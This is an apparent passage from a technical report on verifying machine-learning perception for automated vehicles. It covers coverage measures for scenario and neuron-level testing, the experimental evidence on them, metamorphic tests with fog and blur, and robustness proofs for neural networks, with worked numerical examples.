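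The generator may have caused the remaining gaps. SMIRK's team used MetaCommunications Engineering's AllPairs test combinations generator, an open-source program that lets users filter out invalid combinations. Two examples in its documentation use the same parameters, including four types of employee and five billing intervals. Without a filter, the program produces 22 tests that cover all 20 pairs of employee and interval. With a filter, 17 of these pairs remain valid, but the program's 15 tests cover only 13 of them. If SMIRK's team used a filter, it probably had the same problem, which it could have found by counting the pairs in the finished list.

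The gaps matter most for the construction worker, because someone working in the road is an obvious case for a braking system to handle, and because SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected him more often than any other figure in the verification images. He never starts in the centre of the road, so he never stands in the car's path or walks straight towards it. He also never appears when the car is in its fastest speed class.

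For the simple shapes, complete coverage would need at least 4 × 3 = 12 scenarios, so 13 could have been enough. But none of the 13 contains a stationary shape or one that starts in the centre of the road, although the design includes both classes. SMIRK was therefore never tested with a traffic cone standing still in the road, which is the most ordinary situation involving a cone.

The combinations that seem to have been filtered out would also have been useful for testing whether SMIRK brakes needlessly. SMIRK has to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and a pedestrian walking beside the road is a natural test of the "only if". However, all 25 pedestrian scenarios put the person on a collision course, and the scenarios in which SMIRK must not brake contain only shapes. Tests with a pedestrian beside the road would mainly check the radar logic, but braking needlessly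 for that pedestrian is still ghost braking.

### What coverage measures count

Pairwise coverage counts pairs of classes, and other measures count different things. "100% coverage" can therefore mean very different amounts of testing:

| Measure | What the team counts | What full coverage means |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coverage | Pairs of classes that appear in a test | Every possible pair appears at least once |
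| Situation coverage | Situations on a list that the vehicle has met in tests | It has met every situation on the list |
| Scenario coverage, type I | Parts of the ODD that appear in recorded scenarios | The recordings include every part |
| Scenario coverage, type II | Recorded driving that fits a catalogue of scenario types | The catalogue describes all the driving |
| Graph-based coverage | Road users who match a known traffic pattern | Every road user fits at least one pattern |
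| Small sub-domains | Combinations of place and obstacle size | The team has tested every size step in every place |
| Probabilistic model | Random tests drawn in proportion to real use | No fixed 100%; testing stops when the sample is large enough for the target |

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage in *Situation Coverage* (2015) as a criterion for testing autonomous robots, based on the situations the robot meets rather than the program's code. According to Shinde and colleagues, researchers have proposed situation and combinatorial coverage as practical substitutes for statistical arguments, which require more scenarios than a team can simulate. The coverage percentage depends on how finely the team divides the situations. Dividing "a pedestrian crosses" by light, side and speed can turn one situation into dozens, and the same tests then cover a much lower percentage.

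The two types of scenario coverage come from de Gelder, Buermann and op den Camp (2024). *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) summarises them and adapts type I to training data. The two types can differ widely. If the ODD includes motorways and towns, but a team records only motorway driving and has a good catalogue of motorway scenarios, type II coverage can be 100% while type I coverage would be low.

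Braat and colleagues calculate the coverage of a scene as min(n, c) / n, where c is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns and n is the number the team considers enough. The car leaves a roundabout in 91 of the Singapore scenes in their data, so the coverage of this pattern is 100% for n = 50 and 9% for n = 1,000. Since the scenes are half a second apart, these 91 scenes amount to only about 45 seconds of driving. A high count can therefore come from a few encounters, as with SMIRK's images.

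A fixed list of parameters is also poorly suited to traffic because the number of road users varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) address this in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* by turning each moment of traffic into a graph. Each road user is a node, and edges record who is ahead of whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. The method then searches the graph for small patterns the team has defined, such as two cars in one lane and a third beside them, and calculates the share of nodes that fit a pattern. In a second method, a neural network places similar scenes close together, so a team can look for clusters and unusual scenes without defining patterns first.

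Full coverage by the first method would show that the patterns describe the recorded traffic, but not how often the vehicle had encountered each pattern or how well it had handled it. The graphs also describe relations between road users rather than their appearance, so a scene with a pedestrian in a dark coat can have the same graph as one with a pedestrian in a white coat, unless the team adds clothing as an attribute.

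Schäfer and Cichon instead reduce the ODD until they can test it step by step. Their "micro-ODDs" cover one locomotive in one shunting yard, in sunshine around midday. They divide the route into four sections according to changes in the track layout. The locomotive has to stop for anything in its path, so they replace animals, people and other objects with cubes and don't need a complete list of objects, which no team can write. Eight scenario variations, each tested with seven obstacle sizes (one of which is no obstacle), give 56 test runs.

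Using cubes as test obstacles works only for a system that does not need to know what the obstacle is. SMIRK, for example, should not brake for a cube, so cubes could not stand in for pedestrians in its tests. Shape and material can also affect detection, so a cube of a given size does not represent every object of that size. To cover a whole ODD, the team would need to test many such sub-domains and the transitions between them.

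Wiesbrock's probabilistic model adds a frequency to each class. In the example of cats and dogs, three in seven animals are dogs. If one dog in three is black, black dogs should make up 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7 of the tests. An ODD for trains or cars has too many combinations of properties for anyone to estimate each frequency separately, so Wiesbrock asks the team only for the frequency of each property and a description of how properties depend on one another, such as warmer weather in summer. An algorithm then calculates the frequency of each combination, and its accuracy depends on the team's estimates.

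### What a full score can hide

All these measures start from someone's description of the world, so they cannot count a dimension that the description leaves out. For example, AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) warns that these systems may work poorly in low light or when pedestrians wear high-visibility clothing. The clothing is easy to forget because people wear it to be seen. A team that divided pedestrians only by age, sex and speed could reach 100% coverage without testing anyone wearing it.

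Listing the scenes that a method fails to classify can reveal some omissions. Braat and colleagues searched for nine patterns, such as approaching a junction or following a vehicle. They found none of the nine in 5,457 scenes from Singapore (about 3% of that city's total) and 1,618 from Boston (about 2%). In one of these scenes, the car appears to be in a car park. But their graphs contain no information about weather, so unusual weather could not cause a scene to be left unclassified.

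Variation within a class can hide failures too. A detector that finds SMIRK's one construction worker might miss another in a different jacket. Testers can check a class by testing several different examples from it and comparing their failure rates. If the rates differ clearly, they should split the class. If every test passes, though, a few examples are only weak evidence that the detector works on the rest of the class.

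Failures that need more factors than the team combined are another gap. For SMIRK's six parameters, the minimum number of scenarios rises quickly with the number of factors that the team wants to cover together:

| Factors covered together | Minimum number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 3 | 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 |
| 4 | 270 |
| 5 | 810 |
| 6 | 2,430 |

The real number can be higher, because it may be impossible to fit all the combinations into so few scenarios. A set of 30 scenarios can contain at most a third of the 90 combinations of appearance, direction and starting point. Suppose SMIRK failed only when the construction worker walked straight towards the car from the centre of the road. A complete pairwise set could miss the failure if he started elsewhere in the scenario that paired him with that direction. In practice, filtering out side starts would force him to start in the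 centre, so the set would include this combination. A failure that also required a particular distance and car speed would be much harder to catch.

The team could cover every three-way combination of appearance, distance and direction, since these determine most of what the camera sees, and cover the other parameters in pairs. That choice again depends on knowing which parameters matter.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

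Braat and colleagues tested whether coverage is related to a model's errors. They used driving data from Singapore to train a network that predicts a car's path, then tested it on scenes from Boston. They gave each scene a "competence" score, equal to coverage in the Singapore training data × (1 − complexity). Complexity increases with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the number, speed and closeness of other road users. If the score works, the network should make smaller errors in scenes with high competence.

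Error fell only slightly as the score rose. The correlation between the score and four measures of error ranged from −0.087 to −0.103, so the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of predicted paths that ended more than 2 m from the true position even rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones. Braat and colleagues point out that a network can still predict correctly in an unfamiliar scene, and that their nine patterns may leave out features that affect its performance.

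The experiment is also only indirect evidence about test design. It measured coverage in the training data, whereas a tester needs to know whether a test set with higher coverage reveals more failures. The score combines coverage with complexity, and busy scenes may be harder to predict, so the correlation cannot be attributed to coverage alone.

Schäfer and Cichon show that a systematic test set can find faults. Besides the missed cubes, they found in 56 runs that the locomotive stopped for objects on a neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points and so placed the curves slightly wrong. With no obstacle ahead, the locomotive also failed to stop at its destination, because nobody had programmed it to. In some runs, it recognised a signal correctly but reported the wrong setting in another message. These findings are useful for so few tests, but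 without a comparison with 56 randomly chosen runs, they do not show that the systematic design was better at finding faults.

Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough probabilistic models did better than combinatorial selection. Those experiments measured how well the tests represent accuracy in real use, and a method can estimate accuracy well while finding few unusual failures. Companies use coverage to direct their testing despite this gap in the evidence. For example, Foretellix, which makes testing software for automated driving, uses coverage results to generate scenarios for conditions the tests missed, then checks that those conditions have been covered.

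A fair comparison would give each method the same number of tests on the same detector and count the distinct kinds of failure each finds. SMIRK would be a convenient subject because all 2,430 combinations are few enough to run in a simulator. Researchers could record the failures from that full run, then count how many of them a pairwise set, a random sample and a probabilistic sample would each have caught.

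## Experiments on coverage measured inside the network

Any list of operating conditions may be incomplete, so researchers have also looked for a measure of test coverage that does not need one. They borrowed the idea from ordinary software, where code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. SMIRK, for example, has a branch that switches off its anomaly detector when an object is closer than 10 m. If no test placed an object that close, a coverage report would list the branch as never executed. Code coverage shows which code the tests missed, but full coverage does not prove a program correct.

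A trained network has almost no branches. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions with different values, so one picture of an empty road executes practically all of the code. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that almost every test exercises almost every neuron. Code coverage also relies on treating inputs that run the same code as an equivalence class, whose members should either all pass or all fail. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that this reasoning fails for a network, where an imperceptible change to a few pixels may change the answer.

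### Counting neurons instead of lines

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

A network with three neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs are the brightness of a figure (x) and of the background (y), both from 0 to 1:

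- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, y − x)
- c = max(0, x + y − 1)

The network reports a pedestrian if a + b − c is above 0.3. All three tests below contain one.

| Test | x | y | a | b | c | a + b − c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White coat, dark road | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | found |
| 2. Dark coat, bright road | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | found |
| 3. Grey coat, dark road | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | missed |

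With a threshold of 0, tests 1 and 2 give 100% neuron coverage, so test 3, the only one that reveals a fault, adds no coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two tests cover two of the three neurons, and test 3 still adds no coverage.

K-multisection coverage is a finer measure. It divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts the share of sections that the tests reach. If each neuron ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training and k is 4, tests 1 and 2 reach 5 of the 12 sections, and test 3 adds a sixth. But a lighter coat (x = 0.7) on the same road would also add a sixth section, and the network detects that pedestrian. Coverage rises whenever a test reaches a new section, whether or not the network's answer is right. A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts the neurons that a test pushes above their highest training value.

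Another variant imitates modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use for high-integrity software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The network version applies this idea to neurons in neighbouring layers, using pairs of tests. In its strictest form, sign-sign coverage, a pair of tests covers a connection if one neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the neuron it feeds changes sign. In the example, the output neuron computes a + b − c − 0.3. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.7 with y fixed at 0.2 switches on only a, and the output rises from −0.3 to 0.2, so these two tests cover the connection from a to the output.

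Surprise coverage measures how unusual the neuron outputs in one chosen layer are for each test image, compared with those for the training data. It does this either by estimating how likely the outputs would be among the training images or by comparing distances to the nearest training examples. The tester sets a lower and an upper bound on surprise, divides the range between them into sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach.

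The choice of measure matters a great deal. Usman and colleagues ran the standard 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 through one image classifier, a ResNet20, and got these results:

| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 99.2% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 14.0% |
| K-multisection, k = 10 | 98.8% |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 71.2% |
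| Strong neuron activation | 6.5% |
| Sign-sign | 24.7% |

The classifier got only 68.7% of the images right. Coverage describes the tests, not the model, and these tests did reveal the errors, so the low accuracy is no argument against the measures. The harder problem is that a team could report coverage anywhere from 6.5% to 100% for the same images and network, depending on how it measured coverage.

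### Experiments from 2020 to 2022

In the early evidence for these measures, coverage rose when researchers added adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail, to a test set. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that this also made the test set larger. In their own check, 5,000 ordinary images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

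They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine combinations of model and data, two of them with driving images, they used up to four ways of making adversarial images, which gave 29 cases. For each case they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs, and calculated the rank correlation between that share and coverage.

| Correlation | K-multisection | Strong neuron activation |
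|---|---|---|
| Moderate or stronger, positive (0.4 and above) | 1 case | 5 cases |
| Weak, positive | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five neuron-based measures. Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it on only one network, a VGG-16 image classifier, with 200 test sets and one type of attack. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images in a set was −0.54, so sets with a larger share tended to have lower coverage. This figure does not measure how coverage relates to the number of faults.

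Surprise coverage looked more promising. The version based on likelihood had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations, and it reached 0.99 on driving images with blocked-out patches. But the result depended on the upper bound on surprise, and Chen and colleagues found no guidance on where to set it. When they lowered the bound to leave out the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for one classifier fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

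A safety case for a pedestrian detector mostly concerns ordinary images, and the experiment provides less evidence about these. Chen and colleagues found no moderate or strong correlation between coverage and errors in any of 61 cases. However, their most accurate image classifier makes only about 13 errors per 1,000 images, so the test sets hardly differed in the number of errors, which coverage was supposed to predict.

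Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only unaltered images. Because a hundred misclassified images may have a single cause, they grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, instead of counting each error separately. To check whether the clusters reflected different causes, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one cluster at a time. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose from zero to an average of 67% for one network and 69% for the other, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters. The clusters overlap somewhat but seem to separate different causes.

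They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the number of faults in each set with seven coverage measures. They also tried "geometric diversity", which is calculated without the network under test. A separate network describes each image as a list of numbers, and geometric diversity is the volume that these lists span. For four of the combinations of model and data, the correlation between diversity and faults was 0.25 to 0.39 at every size. In these 20 comparisons (four combinations at five sizes), the correlation for k-multisection coverage ranged from −0.13 to 0.36 and was significant in only 2.

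Aghababaeyan and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that coverage and faults are unrelated in natural test sets. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so they could have missed a weaker one. Diversity also predicts faults only weakly, since a rank correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in ranks.

If coverage finds useful tests, retraining on those tests should improve a model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which replicated and extended a study by Yan and colleagues. They used a program to alter images at random, then divided the altered images that fooled a network into those that raised coverage and those that did not. Models retrained on the first group were not significantly more robust than models retrained on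 the second, on any of 11 measures.

They also compared coverage-driven tests with gradient-based ones, which use the network's parameters to work out which small pixel changes will most increase its error. The gradient-based tests caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001), as expected, since they are designed to cause errors and the coverage-driven tests are designed to reach new neuron states. The coverage-driven tests found partly different failures. Retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the failures found by the coverage-driven program, and tended to make them worse.

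### Newer measures

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. For each layer, it computes the covariance of every pair of neurons, a measure of how much their outputs vary together across the test images. It then averages the absolute values of these covariances within each layer and sums the averages across layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures.

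Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all, because it lacks three properties that such a criterion needs:

- **Adding tests should never reduce coverage.** Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests with +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although nobody has removed a test.
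- **The order of the tests should not matter.** Yuan and colleagues dealt with the first problem by ignoring any test that lowers the score. In the example, the result is then 100 if the larger values come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.
- **There should be a known maximum.** NLC has none, so a team cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

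They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the other layers contribute little to the measure, although Yuan and colleagues intended it to be "layer-wise".

Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing measure, but their arithmetic is easy to check and the objections hold. Surprise coverage has the opposite problem, because its maximum depends on bounds that the tester sets. Chen and colleagues had shown that moving a bound can reverse the result. Nobody has found a measure that avoids both arbitrary settings and an open-ended scale.

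Kim and colleagues also argue that a good coverage measure need not rise with the share of adversarial images, because a test set made up entirely of strange cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This counts against some of the earlier experiments too. On this view, the −0.54 for sign-sign coverage does not prove that the measure is bad, but it does remove a reason for thinking it good, so a team that wants to rely on the measure needs another reason.

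*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and describes newer criteria that look at a model's inputs and outputs as well as its internal states. It still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. One input-based criterion, input distribution coverage, uses an autoencoder to reduce each image to a few features and then counts combinations of feature values, much as pairwise testing does with named conditions. Kim and colleagues describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. But the features have no names, so a reviewer cannot tell whether any of them represents "construction worker".

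The latest large experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The largest was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Altered inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than altered inputs that did not. Coverage seems to have risen mainly because the inputs were new. The result agrees with the earlier ones on images, although the experiment used text models rather than vehicle models.

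### What coverage is still good for

Defenders of these measures mostly make more modest claims. In the study by Ren and colleagues, coverage correctly reflected how widely the inputs varied in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were spread over categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues give the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. Kim and colleagues likewise accept that NLC may help a program generate tests, since a generator needs only a score to increase, not a stopping point.

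Usman and colleagues think coverage can be useful for debugging. Their tool, DNNCov, shows how many tests activate each neuron, and in one small network it showed a neuron that no test had activated. Either the network does not need the neuron or the tests have missed something. Running the training images through the network can help to decide which. If none of them activates the neuron either, it is probably unnecessary. If some do, the training data contain something that the test data lack, and the team can look at those images.

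This check is practical, but perhaps few companies make it. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) cite interviews in which industrial practitioners said such measures were hard to select and apply. Their program, *ADEPT*, runs the main measures through a single interface, which makes them easier to compare but does not establish which one to trust.

### Using the figure in a safety case

In the AMLAS argument, a coverage figure would most naturally support G5.9, the claim that the test data are sufficient, but it can support only a small part of that claim. A team might report that its verification images reached 71% of the sections that neuron outputs occupied in training, with k = 1,000. Others can check this figure if the team also gives the criterion, the layers and every threshold. The figure does not show that the detector has been tested on 71% of what it will meet, or that its failure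 rate is low.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the verification images do not cover large parts of the training range, the team should find out why before relying on the results. High coverage gives little reassurance because it is often easy to reach. In one of Usman and colleagues' networks, a tenth of the test images brought neuron coverage to its maximum. SMIRK's verification data could probably also reach high coverage despite containing only three people.

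For the same reason, a minimum coverage figure is a poor acceptance criterion. A team that has to reach 90% can do so by adding odd images. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage made the images less natural and was sometimes associated with finding fewer defects.

Mutation testing checks a test set more directly by planting faults. Engineers make altered copies of a model, for instance by introducing a common programming mistake before training, and count how many the tests can distinguish from the original. Kim and colleagues made 101 such copies of a classifier, and the standard CIFAR-10 test set detected 44. Some of the other 57 may be harmless, and planted mistakes do not represent every gap in the training data. But the engineers know what each undetected change was, so they can decide whether it matters for safety.

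## Controlled changes to inputs and mathematical proof

Mutation testing alters the model, but engineers can also keep the model the same and alter the test images, for instance by adding fog to a photograph of a pedestrian. The two versions of the photograph then differ only in the fog, so if the detector finds the pedestrian in only one, the fog must be the reason. Engineers can add more fog until the detector fails, and for some kinds of change, they can prove that none below a certain size would make it fail.

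### Metamorphic testing

Altering existing images saves labelling work because engineers can reuse the original labels. For example, adding rain to an image does not change a pedestrian's labelled position. Metamorphic testing needs no labels at all. Engineers specify what relation should hold between the outputs for two related inputs, and count a failure whenever it does not.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, write two relations for traffic-light detectors. If m(i) is the detector's output for image i, and τ is a change to the image, they are:

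- for weather and camera effects, m(τ(i)) = m(i), because rain does not move a traffic light or change its colour;
- for changes to the lights themselves, m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i)), so if an engineer turns a red light green, the detector should report a green light in the same place.

Other tasks have their own relations. If an engineer mirrors a picture of an unmarked road, the steering command should reverse. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a study in which researchers pasted extra objects into background images and compared the detections before and after.

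These tests can miss failures because they check only consistency. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in clear images and loses 10 of them when engineers add fog. The test reveals those 10 failures but not the 5 pedestrians whom the detector missed both times. Engineers can also choose the wrong relation, such as requiring the same output when thick fog completely hides a traffic light or when a car correctly slows down in heavy rain.

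Two projects from 2018 made the method popular for driving. To test networks that output a steering angle, DeepTest changed the weather in road images and shifted or rotated the images. It used neuron coverage to guide the search for new images. DeepRoad produced more realistic scenes with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. Hawkins and colleagues list both as possible sources of verification evidence. For DeepRoad, they want the evidence to include each scenario, the model's output and the correct label.

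### Recent results for traffic lights

Lu and colleagues applied 12 kinds of change to two public collections of traffic-light images and tested four detectors. Mean average precision fell by 39.8% on average. For example, YOLOv5's score on one collection fell from 0.615 to 0.422. The size of the fall varied widely with the type of change:

| Change | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Rotating the traffic lights by 90° | 63.9% |
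| Motion blur | 63.5% |
| Fog | 50.3% |
| Making the lights smaller, as if further away | 17.1% |

Some of these falls in the detectors' scores may be due to poor image editing. Graduate students inspected the altered images from the larger collection and judged 27.9% unnatural. The share was under 10% for motion blur but between 32% and 56% for fog, so the result for blur is more convincing than the result for fog. When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the scores fell less.

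Newer image generators have not solved this problem. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to create metamorphic driving tests. People rated 118 of its altered scenes and scored 64.5% of them better than neutral, though agreement among the raters was only fair. Some complained that the pictures were blurry and unnaturally smooth.

Retraining on altered images raised the detectors' scores on such images by 67.5% on average, while their scores on the original photographs hardly changed. The training images had the same editing effects as the test images, so the gain is weak evidence that the detectors would do better in real fog.

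The results of metamorphic tests could also help engineers choose which tests to run next. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that engineers seldom use them this way, because teams often run metamorphic tests as a separate check.

### From recorded images to a moving car

A detector's score on altered images does not show how the car would drive. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied how such changes affect both detection and driving, using 41 kinds of change to camera images and 31 to lidar data. They applied the changes to recordings, then to recordings replayed on the computers of a Volkswagen Passat, and finally to live sensor data while the Passat drove itself along a street at up to 30 km/h.

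Some camera changes that looked mild on recordings still led to lane departures or collisions, and some that looked severe had little visible effect on the driving. One reason is that an average can hide a few large steering errors. Another is that errors build up in a moving car. At 30 km/h, a car whose heading is 2° off drifts sideways by about 29 cm per second, so its camera takes the next image from a position off the original path. In a recording, the next image comes from the original path regardless of the steering error, so the drift doesn't appear.

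The lidar changes mostly made the system lose objects, while the positions of those it still detected stayed fairly accurate. These losses were also a poor predictor of how the car drove. However, the lidar system groups points by geometry instead of using a trained detector, so this result may not apply to systems that use one.

The small camera network predicts steering directly from images. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it on 292,000 images from the 450 m street where they also tested it, so the experiment shows how it handles new weather in a familiar place. Further training on altered images made it more robust to rain, glare and sensor faults without harming its normal driving.

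Live tests also limit how realistic the changes can be. Full physical models of snow and fog ran too slowly for the car, so Lambertenghi and colleagues used a simpler rule for lidar. The rule keeps a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where a higher α means worse weather. With α = 0.02 per metre, it keeps about 82% of points at 10 m and 37% at 50 m.

### How much fog is too much?

To check whether the stop-sign detector matches a highly competent driver in fog, Paterson and colleagues propose adding more and more fog to the verification images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then comparing that fog level with the level expected in normal operation. In their plot, which is illustrative rather than measured from a real detector, mean average precision drops below the requirement at a fog level of 0.5.

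Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, provide the tool for this test. It replaces each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εc

where c is the colour of the fog and ε is the fog level. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only fog is visible. Suppose a sign has white letters with a brightness of 0.9 on a background of 0.3, and the fog has a brightness of 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the letters become 0.85 and the background 0.55, so the difference between them halves from 0.6 to 0.3.

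To compare 0.5 with real fog, the team has to convert it into a visibility. Contrast fades with distance in the same way as the lidar points, so a share e^(−αd) is left after d metres. Visibility V is roughly the distance at which 5% is left, which makes α about 3/V. The formula for x′ leaves a share of 1 − ε, so

ε ≈ 1 − e^(−3d/V)

| Visibility | ε for a sign at 20 m | at 50 m | at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
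| 1,000 m (the usual upper limit for fog) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 m | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The stop-sign requirements apply within 80 m. At that distance, ε reaches 0.5 when visibility falls to about 350 m, which is fairly light fog. A detector with the illustrated limit would therefore not be good enough for a car that may drive in ordinary fog. The team would have to improve the detector, exclude such fog from the ODD, or show that detecting signs later is still safe.

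This conversion is approximate. The tool adds the same amount of fog to every pixel, which is reasonable for a small picture of one sign. In a full camera image, nearby objects should be clearer than distant ones, and real fog may also cause glare and leave water on the lens. Comparing the limit with expected fog also does not test the original aim, because nobody has measured how well a competent driver spots signs at the same fog level.

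Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran the test on six real networks that classify German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear images got 98.8% right and another got 98.4%, but the second did better above a fog level of about 0.7. One class of sign, apparently 50 km/h, seemed almost immune to fog because these two networks both classified an image of pure fog as that sign.

This kind of test can also miss a failure at a lower fog level. DeepCert finds the limit for each image by binary search. It tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval. For one image from a set of everyday photographs, it found a limit of 0.365. A mathematical check showed that the network was already wrong at 0.0723. The network was right again at 0.18 and 0.2, so the binary search had skipped the first range of failures.

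### Local robustness and a proof by hand

A proof covers every change within a stated bound, including those that no test has tried. The property that engineers most often try to prove is local robustness. A classifier N is locally robust at an image x, with bound δ, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i.

The property holds if changing each pixel value by at most δ never changes the network's answer. It can hold even when the answer is wrong, so engineers usually start from images that the network classifies correctly.

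Testing cannot establish this property, even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are 3^3,072 possible images. A proof instead involves calculating the range of outputs for all of them together.

A network with two neurons shows how. It has two pixels, x and y, and reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero:

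- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 0.9)
- score = a − b

For the image x = 0.6, y = 0.3, the score is 0.3. To check robustness for δ = 0.1, start with the ranges of the pixels and work forwards:

1. x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and y between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. x − y lies between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so a does too.
3. x + y − 0.9 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative values become zero, so b lies between 0 and 0.2.
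4. The score lies between 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation does not prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. It does not show a failure either, because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which never occur together. a is smallest at x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, where b is 0.

Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. When the input to b is between −0.2 and 0.2, the bent line of b never rises above the straight line 0.5(x + y − 0.7). The score is therefore at least x − y − 0.5(x + y − 0.7) = 0.5x − 1.5y + 0.35. The minimum of this expression is 0, which is better than −0.1 but still not above zero.

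The remaining uncertainty comes from b, which is off for some images in the range and on for others. Branch and bound splits the problem at that point:

- If b is off, the score is a, which is at least 0.1.
- If b is on, the score is (x − y) − (x + y − 0.9) = 0.9 − 2y. Since y is at most 0.4, this is at least 0.1.

The score is above zero in both cases, so the network is robust for δ = 0.1. By the same reasoning, it is robust for any bound below 0.15. With δ = 0.2, the image x = 0.4, y = 0.5 is allowed, and its score is 0. This counterexample disproves robustness for that bound.

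For large networks, a program calculates a bound, splits a neuron or an input range if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats these steps until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Good bounds matter because 30 undecided neurons could produce more than a billion cases, and the program doesn't have to split a case further once a bound settles it.

DeepCert applies the same approach to fog. It uses a solver called Marabou to check whether any fog level up to a given limit makes the network score a wrong class at least as high as the right one. If none does, the network is robust to simulated fog up to that limit.

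### ACAS Xu, an early success

The first well-known proofs of this kind came from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one version uses 45 small neural networks to choose between five pieces of advice about turning. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one. Checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

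These checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

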